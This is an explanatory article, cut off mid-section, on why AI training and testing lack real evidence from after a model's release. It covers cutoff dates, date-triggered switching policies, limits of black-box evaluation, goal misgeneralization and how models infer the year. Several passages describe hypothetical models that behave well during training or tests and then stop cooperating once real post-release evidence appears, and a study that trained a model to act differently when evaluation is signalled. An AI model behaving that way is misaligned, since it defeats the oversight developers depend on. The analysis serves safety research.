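# Future dates in AI training data and how far fake ones can replace them

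## What dates a language model sees, and why they stop

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains a neural network on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next word well. The model then produces answers, essays and software by predicting one word after another. All of the training documents date from before a certain day. People use the model after that day, often for a year or more, and give it questions and files about things that happened after the developer collected the documents.

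This gap matters for predicting how a model will behave, because developers test the model and try to train away the bad behaviour they find before the public uses it. A tester can tell a model that the year is 2040 but has no real text or events from 2040 to show it. Researchers have tried two substitutes, invented text from later years and real events that they hold back from training, but neither fully replaces real data from the period when the public will use the model.

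### From cutoff to retirement

Training a language model has two broad parts. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from a very large general collection, much of it from the web. The training cutoff is the date after which almost no text enters that collection. In post-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant using example answers and reinforcement learning (the model tries responses, and training strengthens the ones that score well). Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, says Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pre-trained on large, diverse datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training". The company then releases the model and eventually retires it, switching it off so that requests to it fail.

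Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the dates for one model in use in late 2026: a training cutoff of June 2026, a release on 1 September 2026 and retirement no earlier than 1 September 2027. The model was therefore released two to three months after its pre-training text ended, and is due to stay in service for at least twelve months, all of them after the cutoff.

Other Claude models follow the same pattern, with different intervals between the dates. The older cutoffs in the table come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and the retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* is the source for that model. The release date of Opus 3 comes from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures when models' knowledge of the news ends. The last column measures time from the end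 of the cutoff month.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Retirement | Cutoff to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 28 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | not before 9 June 2027 | at least 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | not before 1 September 2027 | at least 14 months |

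By the end of its service, Opus 3 could receive text more than two years newer than anything in its pre-training data. Retirement may not be permanent, because Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has no enforceable retirement date, so somebody could run a 2024 download in 2040.

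A model's knowledge can become less reliable before its training data ends. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but the older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and training data up to July 2025. This gap probably exists because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so data collected up to July includes only a small part of what will eventually be written about June.

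Post-training can give a model some knowledge of events after its cutoff. Anthropic's training data includes user feedback and synthetic text from other models, and a developer could easily gather such material after closing the main collection. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model they tested 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for every week. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 and ran an algorithm that finds abrupt changes in the scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it found one break in September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI declared, and another in April 2022. A later stage of training may have supplied some news from the months between.

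Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial pre-training run, but more than a dozen models from nine companies show a break in the same month. A common cause, such as a change in the difficulty of the questions or in the web data that everyone uses, seems more likely than nine companies ending a training phase at the same time.

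Post-training ends before a model is released, however late it runs. Pęzik and colleagues treat an open-weight model's release date as a hard upper bound on its knowledge cutoff, since the published file does not change. A company that serves a model from its own computers could update it later without renaming it, but that update would also be finished before people used it.

### Three things "the date" can mean

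Suppose that on 5 December 2026 an engineer tests a model with a prompt that begins "Current date: 14 March 2040". Below that line, the engineer pastes an old email thread that says the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare was shot dead outside a New York hotel "yesterday". The killing happened on 4 December 2024.

A stated date is the date a prompt or document gives, and anyone can set it to any value. In this input it is 14 March 2040. World evidence is everything else in an input that shows when it was made, such as events, prices, software versions and who holds which office. Here it points to 5 December 2024. The true date, the day the model is running, is 5 December 2026. The input doesn't show the true date, and a model has no direct access to it. The model has only its input and what it learned in training.

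In ordinary use the three mostly agree, which is why one word usually does for all of them. They come apart in archives, in tests and on machines with a broken clock, and they obey different rules. Write *t* for the true date, *e* for the date of the latest real event that an input reflects, and *s* for the stated date. Nobody can report an event that has not happened, so for authentic material

*e* ≤ *t*,

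while *s* can be anything. Training takes place before the release date *r*, so during training *t* < *r* and therefore *e* < *r* as well. After release, *t* moves past *r* and *e* can follow it. Inputs with *e* > *r* are routine in use and absent from training, and no choice of *s* changes that.

### How a date reaches a model

Models learn about dates partly from regularities in their training text. Web pages carry datelines and copyright years, and sentences about 1960 tend to use the past tense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is open to inspection. They counted the phrase "In [year]" for every year from 1900 to 2100 in each stage of training. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training, 2010 in the second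 and 2023 in the post-training data. OLMo 2's cutoff is December 2023, so the most frequent year in each pre-training stage is more than a decade before the cutoff. A model can still get close to its own cutoff from such regularities, especially tense.

Software supplies a date much more directly. Before a chat model receives a user's message, code called a chat template arranges the conversation into the format the model was trained on. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that the templates of many recent open models, including some from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI, also write a date into the hidden preamble. The template nearly always takes this date from the computer's clock at the time of the request. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the date appears directly below the model's knowledge cutoff. IBM's and Mistral's templates add the date only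 when the caller has not supplied a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

Few people notice this line, which the user never typed. The same test run on two different days sends two different prompts, which is enough to change some of the answers. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation packages and found that none fixes the date by default. Of 16 published papers that ran models with such templates, none gave the date that went into the prompt, though 13 named the graphics processor. A machine with a badly set clock can send 1 January 1970 or 1 January 2000, so a stated date can accidentally be decades wrong.

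Dates also reach a model through files that a user pastes, pages that a search returns, and the timestamps and package versions that a coding agent finds in a folder. Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, is the usual remedy for stale knowledge. Such material contains evidence about the world as well as stated dates. It is the only one of these routes that can bring real news from after release to a model whose weights no longer change, since the template's date line, even when accurate, contains no news.

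### Text about the future and text from the future

A training collection that ends in June 2026 mentions many later years. The prospectus for a thirty-year bond issued in 2010 gives 2040 as the year it matures. Climate reports give temperatures for 2050 and 2100, novelists set stories in 2077, and typos turn 2023 into 2032. All of this text about the future was written before the cutoff, so it contains only what people knew, expected or imagined at the time. No collection has text from the future, such as a notice written in 2040 that the borrower had repaid the bond or defaulted.

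The counts by van Adrichem and colleagues run to 2100, but they were published as normalized frequencies, which show the shape of the curve but not the number of mentions of 2040 or any other year. The researchers preferred to count the phrase "In [year]" rather than bare four-digit numbers, because many such numbers are not years. For example, 2048 is a common size for a block of computer memory. Counting every number that looks like a future year would therefore overstate how much information a collection contains about those years.

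People can write about scheduled events before they happen, but only some of the details are known. In another part of the same study, van Adrichem and colleagues wrote 29 prompts, covering 2010 to 2028, that identify a year by naming an event instead of giving the number. The prompts for past years name specific events such as the Snowden revelations, the storming of the US Capitol and the Hollywood strikes. After 2026 the list has a single entry, the 2028 Summer Olympics in Los Angeles. The host city is public knowledge years ahead, but the medal table is not. They call the shortage of future events a fundamental limitation of the method, since facts about the far future do not exist yet and nobody can write prompts about them.

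Pęzik and colleagues had to make the same distinction for each question, because they wanted questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the news broke. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidates from news articles, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713. They rejected the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022 because any calendar gives it in advance, but the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive met their standard of unpredictability.

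A model can guess correctly about an event it knows nothing about. One of their questions asks who won a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, and a model with no knowledge of the match will be right half the time. Similarly, some forecasts in any training collection will turn out to be correct, but nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones at the time of training. A model trained on a thousand predictions about 2040 has therefore learned only what people before its cutoff thought about 2040.

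### Why "2040" is free and the events of 2040 are not

Changing the stated date takes a few keystrokes. OLMo 2 splits a four-digit year such as 2040 into two tokens, the units of text that a model processes. van Adrichem and colleagues changed one line of the prompt to set the current year to each of the 351 values from 1900 to 2250. Zahran and colleagues searched over dates with any day from 1 to 31, any month and any year from 0000 to 9999. That makes about 3.7 million dates, including impossible ones such as 31 February. A date line can hold any of them because it is text, and the software doesn't have to check whether it is true.

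To train a model on real evidence of events in 2040, a developer would need to know who governed each country, which companies had failed, what things cost and which version of each programming language was current, along with the countless small details that ordinary documents mention in passing. Most of these facts do not exist yet, so no amount of money or computing power can supply them. A developer can commission forecasts or have another model write a newspaper for March 2040, but that text would still be written before anyone could know what happened that year.

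Developers can get real text from future dates by waiting, but it comes too late for the model that lacked it. In 2040, a developer can train on that year's newspapers, but the resulting model will have a cutoff in 2040 and users in 2041. The same thing already happens over months. Events from February to June 2026 came after the cutoff of Claude Fable 5. The training data of Fable 5.1 covers those months, but not July onward. Anthropic's *Models overview* from November 2026 lists a successor, Fable 5.2, whose period of use is later but whose knowledge cutoff is still June 2026.

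## Why training cannot rule out a change of behaviour after its last date

All of a model's training examples predate its release, so two models can score identically on every example and still respond differently to the first real news story from 2030.

### Two policies with the same score

A policy is a rule that gives, for each input, the probabilities of the possible responses. Call one policy *steady*: it responds well to every input, whatever the date. Now pick a date *T* that is no earlier than the release date *r*. The *switching* policy copies the steady one until the input reflects a real event from after *T*, and then does something harmful. With *e*(*x*) again standing for the date of the latest real event in an input *x*,

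switching(*x*) = steady(*x*) if *e*(*x*) ≤ *T*,

switching(*x*) = harmful(*x*) if *e*(*x*) > *T*.

A training loss is an average penalty over the training inputs:

*J*(policy) = average of ℓ(*x*, policy(*x*)).

The penalty ℓ can be any function of the input and the response. Every training input has *e*(*x*) < *r* ≤ *T*, so the two policies respond to it with the same probabilities and incur the same penalty. Every term in the average is the same for both, so *J*(steady) = *J*(switching). More examples or a stricter penalty would not distinguish the two policies.

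The two policies also earn the same expected reward in reinforcement learning, even though the model's actions affect its later inputs. Both policies start an episode from the same input and choose actions with the same probabilities, so the probabilities of the next input are also the same. The whole episode runs before *r*, so that input also predates release, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

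In environment randomization, a developer varies features of the training situations, such as the language, task, tools and stated date, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. The two policies agree at every combination of these features as long as *e* ≤ *T*, so they also agree on average over any mixture of combinations. To separate them with authentic material, the developer would have to move *e* past *T*, which requires events that have not happened yet.

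The one exception is training methods that also penalize the weights themselves, whatever the responses are. Weight decay, for instance, pushes all weights towards zero. A network that implements the switch might need more or larger weights than one that doesn't, and would then incur a larger penalty. The proof shows only that the data fit both policies equally well, not that training would ever produce the switching one.

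### Stated dates from 2020 to 2045

Suppose a developer in late 2026 builds training examples from real files and gives each one a stated year, drawn at random from the 26 years between 2020 and 2045 inclusive. The penalty is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a good one.

| Rule | Training examples that trigger it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never misbehave | none | 0 |
| Misbehave when the prompt says 2030 or later | 16 in 26 | 0.62 |
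| Misbehave when the world evidence shows 2030 or later | none | 0 |
| Misbehave when the prompt and the world evidence both do | none | 0 |

Training will quickly remove the rule that depends on the prompt alone. The chance that it goes ten examples without a penalty is (10/26)¹⁰, or about 1 in 14,000. Randomizing the stated date is worth doing because such a rule would otherwise survive.

Training never penalises the rule that depends on world evidence, because none of the files reflects an event from 2030. It never penalises the rule that requires both signs either, because the files come from 2026 or earlier even when the prompt says 2035. Drawing years up to 9999 would still leave both losses at zero. In ordinary use in 2030, the date line and the files will agree, and both rules will cause harm.

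Randomizing the stated year may also make world evidence matter more. A random year doesn't help the model predict when the files were written, so if a task depends on that date, the model can do well only by using the files.

### Training on a guess about 2030

The developer could also invent the missing evidence. Let *P* be the distribution of inputs the model will receive in 2030, and let *Q* be the developer's guess at it, such as a collection of made-up news stories, emails and software logs. The developer wants a low average loss under *P* but can only draw samples from *Q*.

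Training on *Q* does penalise a crude rule such as "misbehave at any sign of 2030", provided the made-up stories look as if they came from 2030. This is because a network has no direct access to *e* and can only respond to text that looks as if it came from that year. The rules that remain are narrower. They depend on features that real inputs from 2030 have and invented ones lack, or the reverse.

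The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* measures how much room remains for such rules. It is the largest difference |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all sets of inputs *A*. It equals 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some test separates them perfectly. If losses lie between 0 and 1, any policy's average losses under *P* and *Q* differ by at most this distance.

Suppose 90% of real inputs from 2030 have some feature and only 1% of the invented ones do. A policy that misbehaves exactly when the feature is present has a loss of 0.01 in training and 0.90 in use. With 10,000 invented inputs, the policy would misbehave on about 100 of them, and training could probably correct it. If none of the invented inputs has the feature, training never penalizes the policy.

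Nobody can calculate the distance in advance, because that would require samples from *P*. A large distance also doesn't mean that a trained network can detect the difference, since the best test might depend on facts about 2030 that the network never learned. Experiments are needed to find out how well a model can tell *Q* from *P*.

### Lower bounds on black-box testing

A developer who can't train the switch away might still hope to find it by testing. In black-box testing, the tester sees a model's responses but not its weights. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved how badly such tests can mislead when a model behaves differently on a set of trigger inputs. The result uses these quantities:

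- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger, or an upper limit on it.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger, or a lower limit on it.
- *L* is the difference between the model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, with all losses between 0 and 1.
- *m* is the number of tests, drawn independently from the test distribution.

The tester wants to estimate the model's average loss in real use. The model may be safe, or it may be an unsafe one that matches the safe one on everything except triggers. For any method of estimation, the expected error in the worse of these two cases is at least

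(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

The factor (1 − ε)^*m* is the probability that all *m* tests miss the triggers, and δ*L* is the gap between the two models' losses in use. The bound shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. With ε = 0.001, the tester needs 1,000 tests on average to hit a trigger, and 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of hitting at least one.

If the tests never contain the trigger, then ε = 0, so (1 − ε)^*m* = 1 and the bound stays at δ*L*/4 however many tests *m* are run. Suppose that by 2031 half of a model's inputs reflect events from 2030 or later, and that the unsafe model always causes harm on those inputs and never on others. Then δ = 0.5 and *L* = 1, so the bound is 0.125.

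The actual situation is somewhat worse, because the test results are the same whether the true loss is 0 or 0.5. The best the tester can do is guess 0.25, which is wrong by δ*L*/2 = 0.25 either way.

An adaptive tester chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava's lower bound for this case is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is zero when ε = 0. The proof hides the triggers at random among all inputs, so they are as rare in use as in testing, and ε = 0 means there are none. Evidence from 2030 is absent before release but common afterwards, so the zero bound gives no reassurance about it. An adaptive tester who uses only authentic material will get the same answers from both models, whatever questions they ask. A tester who invents material might happen to write a trigger, but is then relying on the overlap between *Q* and *P*.

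Srivastava also considered testers who can look inside the model with a probe, a tool that estimates from the weights and the input whether the trigger condition is active. A probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. For a probe with γ = 0.8, the theorem requires about 62,000 samples from testing and as many from real use to estimate the loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, so a developer in 2026 cannot meet the condition for 2030. Substituting samples from *Q* adds an error of up to *L* times the total variation distance. Researchers might still find a suspicious mechanism in the weights without these samples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

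Srivastava proved these worst-case results by constructing models with hidden triggers, and notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The results matter for dates because a clean test record, however long, puts no upper bound on the harm from a trigger that the tests could not contain.

### Goals and rewards that training leaves open

A similar result comes from research on goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution available in training. They prove that in such an environment, if a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one that pursues the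 wrong goal under other distributions.

One of their examples is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. Even if every label in training is right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" score equally. The two goals lead to different labels on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. For dates, the goals could be "help the user" and "help the user until *T*". The theorem assumes that the training method is not biased towards any of the agents that are optimal in training. It would not apply to a method biased strongly enough towards the better goal.

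Randomization can help when situations that separate the goals are available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". The paper proves that ordinary training on randomized mazes can leave the corner rule in place if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. The loss from failing on those mazes is then smaller than the imperfection that training tolerates.

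Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese. They prove that a policy that nearly minimizes this worst shortfall will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, current methods of this kind were better than randomization at preventing the corner rule, but they sometimes failed.

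The remedy works only if the adversary can build mazes that reveal which goal the agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and say that other assumptions may be necessary if no maze available before deployment separates the goals. The same problem arises with authentic evidence from 2030, which is not available before deployment. An adversary can choose any stated date or any sample from *Q*, but it cannot choose a sample from *P*. The share of revealing situations in training is therefore exactly zero, and even perfect optimization would leave the wrong goal in place.

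A developer might instead try to work out a model's goal from its behaviour across many environments. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring the reward an agent is maximizing from its actions. A single environment is not enough, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward as fully as theory permits, with few experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant.

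A calendar date prevents this kind of identification. Rolland, Viano and colleagues proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no number of observed agents is enough if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose value depends only on its own past value. A date fits that definition because no action speeds it up or slows it down. Suppose an agent receives five extra points on every day of 2030, whatever it does. The bonus never changes which action is best, so nobody can detect it from behaviour.

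For the same reason, that bonus is harmless. A reward that favours different *actions* after 2030 is dangerous, and an observer could discover it by watching the agent in 2030. Rolland and colleagues assume that the observer knows each agent's policy in every state. They also give conditions for predicting the best behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward, but the new environment has the same states as the old ones. Neither result covers states that nobody has been able to observe.

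### Green, grue and the choice of language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. If *t* is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these claims imply different colours for an emerald first examined after *t*. The steady policy corresponds to green and the switching policy to grue.

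Objecting that grue is an artificial compound of two colours and a date doesn't settle the matter, as Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green would be the artificial compound, because they would define it as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise".

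Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have long used "green" in successful predictions but have not used "grue" this way, so they are entitled to extend only "green" to new cases. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations between its sentences.

It is unclear how far this answer carries over to neural networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people notice the similarity of green things because noticing it was useful to their ancestors. Image-recognition networks did not evolve this way, and they rely on some features that people cannot understand. Language models are probably closer to people in this respect, since they learn from text in which people use their entrenched words. But that text also contains many rules that change on a set date, such as tax laws.

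Appealing to simplicity raises the problem of language again, because how simple a theory is depends on the language used to state it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares the grue speaker to a programmer whose language has a built-in function for 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy* but none for multiplication, so ordinary multiplication takes a complicated program. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) makes the more general point that for any theory that fits the data, there is a language in which the theory is simple.

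In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, each extra bit in a rule's shortest program roughly halves the rule's initial weight. Naming one year out of 128 takes 7 bits in an ordinary programming language, so specifying the year in which behaviour switches divides a rule's weight by about 128. But a developer who fears a switch in *any* of those years must add the weights of all 128 such rules, which cancels that reduction. Only the bits needed to describe the date check and the harmful behaviour still lower the total.

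Evidence from before *T* then does not change the odds between the steady and switching rules. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are the initial odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two rules gave to the data, and that ratio is 1 because both gave the same probability. *Law without law* (2017) discusses a test whose answer flips after a very large number of observations *N*, and points out that its guarantee of continued regularity holds only in the long run. An observer who has not yet reached *N* has no assurance that the flip will not come.

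Goodman's puzzle differs from the AI case because the colour of emeralds doesn't depend on what anyone infers, whereas a model's future behaviour depends on which rule the training process selected. A training process that reliably selects green-like rules will therefore produce models that behave in green-like ways.

### The case for a simple rule

The main reply is that learning favours simple rules, and nothing in training pushes towards a date switch. Training strengthens part of the network when that part improves performance on the examples. A part that acts only after *T* improves nothing before *T*, and weight decay tends to shrink it. It is therefore hard to see why a model would acquire an elaborate plan for 1 January 2030 that no example rewarded.

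The two-policy proof also applies to more than dates. One could write a switching policy for any combination of words that never appeared in training, and nearly every long conversation contains such a combination. Models mostly still work well in those conversations, so a switching policy's equal training score is not enough reason to expect a model to switch.

Some theory supports the reply. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links the size of a network's weights to the length of the shortest program for the same function, and concludes that keeping weights small already strongly favours simple functions. This partly answers the grue speaker, because the network's own structure supplies the language in which simplicity is measured.

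However, a preference for simplicity does not guarantee that the preferred rule is the one the developer wanted. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys attempts to explain why modern networks generalize so well. Classical learning theory proves a connection between generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and they have no such proof. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that every learning method has built-in assumptions that help in some circumstances and fail in others.

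Even so, the reply is convincing against an arbitrary switch, because a developer has little reason to expect a model to turn harmful on some date for no purpose. It is much weaker when the change of behaviour follows from something that training would tend to produce.

### Changes that need no date switch

Suppose training has given a model a goal that concerns the outside world, and the model can work out that misbehaving in training would lead the developer to change that goal. Behaving well until training ends would then serve the goal. This plan doesn't depend on a particular date, because evidence of real events from after release proves that training for that release is over, and a model that recognizes such evidence can infer when to stop cooperating. The extra complexity lies in the goal and the reasoning, and a capable model may already have the reasoning for other purposes. Training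 would reward this model as much as one that simply wanted to help.

Tests have the same weakness. A post on the Alignment Forum, *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, argues that alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model can't reliably tell them from deployment.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, separates strategic dependence, where a model behaves differently under evaluation because that serves some objective, from fragility, where it has overfitted to features of the tests. Both look the same to an evaluator who sees only the tests. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. The experiment shows that such behaviour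 is easy to install on purpose, but not how often it arises by accident.

A model can also change its behaviour without any strategy, because it learned a rule that happened to hold until release. For example, a software agent might learn to ask permission before it touches a live payment system. If every such system in training belongs to one of a dozen well-known companies, the rule "ask when the system belongs to one of these companies" scores as well as "ask when real money is at stake". An agent that learned the first rule would not ask permission in 2030 when it meets a payment company founded in 2028.

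This kind of failure can be more likely when the substitute goal is simpler than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) predicts that the substitute goals agents learn will be easier to learn than the intended ones. For example, checking a short list of names is easier than judging whether money is at stake. The paper also says that an agent will not necessarily learn a substitute goal just because one exists. Whether it does depends on the biases of the model and the training method.

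*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example in which the two goals lead to different behaviour only after time has passed. An agent in a grid world collects apples, along with shields that protect it from monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes nearly always had monsters around them during training. In longer episodes, they still collected more shields and fewer apples after the monsters had gone than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on episodes of intermediate length fixed the problem because those agents met situations without monsters. The researchers could provide that later experience by running the simulation for longer, but a developer in 2026 cannot do this with the real world.

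## How language models work out what year it is

The date can change a model's behaviour only if the model can infer it. If the prompt contains no date or recent news, the model must rely on what it learned in training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that training leaves a model with two separate estimates of the current year, one reflected in the tense of the verbs it writes and the other in its answer when asked the year. After post-training, both usually fall within a year of the end of the training data, so they are usually too early by the time anyone uses the model.

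### Verb tense and direct questions

The associative current year is the year at which a model's verbs switch from past tense to present or future tense. The researchers give the model a short opening such as "In 1960 there" and record the probabilities of the next word. For 1960 the likely continuations are "was" and "were". For 2045 they are "is", "are" and "will". The researchers step through the years in order, and the associative current year is the first one for which

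P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will).

They count present and future together because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events, as in "In 2030 there is a World Cup". Other wordings gave similar results, including sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The streets were crowded in 2019".

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. To measure it, the researchers use ten questions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" A base model, which has only been pre-trained, tends to continue text rather than answer questions, so they give it openings such as "Today, the year is". They take the most probable answer to each prompt, average the years and round the result.

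### Estimating the cutoff from tense

van Adrichem and colleagues measured the associative current year of 13 base models and compared it with each model's training cutoff. The average error was 0.85 years, or about ten months. An older method based on perplexity was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the actual tokens of the text the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, then

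perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is 1 if the model predicts every token perfectly and 10 if it gives each token a probability of one in ten. Text from a model's training data usually has a lower perplexity than similar text that wasn't in it. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used this difference in *Dated Data* to date a model's knowledge. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. The model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia is the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity.

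Here are six of the thirteen models:

| Base model | Training cutoff | Switch of tense | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | early 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

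Almost all of tense's advantage over perplexity comes from the newer models. For the five models with a 2020 cutoff, estimates from perplexity are off by six months and estimates from tense by about five months. For the other eight, perplexity is off by about four years on average and tense by a little over one year.

Cheng and colleagues had already explained why perplexity does so badly on newer models. These models' training data combines many crawls of the web, and a new crawl contains plenty of old pages. The software used to remove duplicates misses copies that differ by a few words, so many old versions of the same Wikipedia article remain. RedPajama's data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model's perplexity is lowest for versions from 2019. Another collection, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included articles from other sites that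 had copied them.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which uses perplexity to find the version of Wikipedia that a model learned best. The date of that version is useful to someone asking the model about tax rules, but it can be years earlier than the date of the newest text in the training data. Some of the 2.71 years is a real difference between these two dates, not a measurement error.

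The thirteen models also amount to fewer than thirteen independent tests. The five oldest were all trained on one collection, the Pile, and the three Llama models share a family and a cutoff. Six separate successes would be a fairer count. The tense measure also gives only a whole year. When the researchers added a month to the prompt, the average error fell slightly to 0.75 years. More than half of the total error came from OLMo 2 7B, whose verbs did not switch tense until January 2029. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average.

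Most of the whole-year errors are early. Eight of the thirteen models switch tense before their cutoff year, four switch in the right year and one switches a year late.

### Where the two years come from

The tense measure tracks the pre-training text. OLMo 2's pre-training has two stages, a long one on a general web collection and a shorter one on a smaller, more carefully selected mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues built simple counting models from samples of each stage's data. One counts how often each verb comes directly after "In [year] there", and the other counts how often each year and verb appear anywhere in the same sentence. They then found the year at which each counting model switches tense.

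| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact phrase count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence count | 2017 | 2023 |

All four years move later in the second stage. Within each stage, the networks' switch year stays roughly constant, and it persists through post-training. The two stages differ in more than their dates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dates, but word counts alone predict most of the movement.

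This result is compatible with 2008 and 2010 being the most frequent years in the same data, because the tense measure depends on the proportion of past-tense verbs among mentions of a year, however few mentions there are. A collection may contain ten times as many sentences about 2008 as about 2022, but if most of the sentences about 2022 were written in 2022 or earlier, they will still be in the present or future tense.

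The same reasoning suggests why the switch tends to come early. Past-tense sentences about 2022 were mostly written in 2023 or later, so a collection that ends in 2023 contains relatively few of them. Sentences about 2022 in the present and future tenses can therefore still outnumber those in the past tense, even though the year is over.

The stated answer, by contrast, became consistent only during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. At the end of pre-training, OLMo 2 1B gave different years for the ten openings, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of 60%. The later parts of post-training hardly changed the answer.

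Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions, or because the examples mention 2023 more often than any other year. To separate the two, the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, and trained the 1B model again. It now answered 2021, again with no variation between prompts, but the probability of that answer fell to 19%. A control model trained on the complete data answered 2023 with a probability of 47.5%. Learning to answer questions is therefore enough to make the answers consistent across prompts, and the years in the examples move the answer from 2021 to 2023. It is unclear why the model answers 2021 without them, but the remaining examples may still contain clues to their date, such as product names.

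Since OLMo 2's pre-training data runs to December 2023, its confident answer was already wrong on the day of release.

### Tracing both years inside the network

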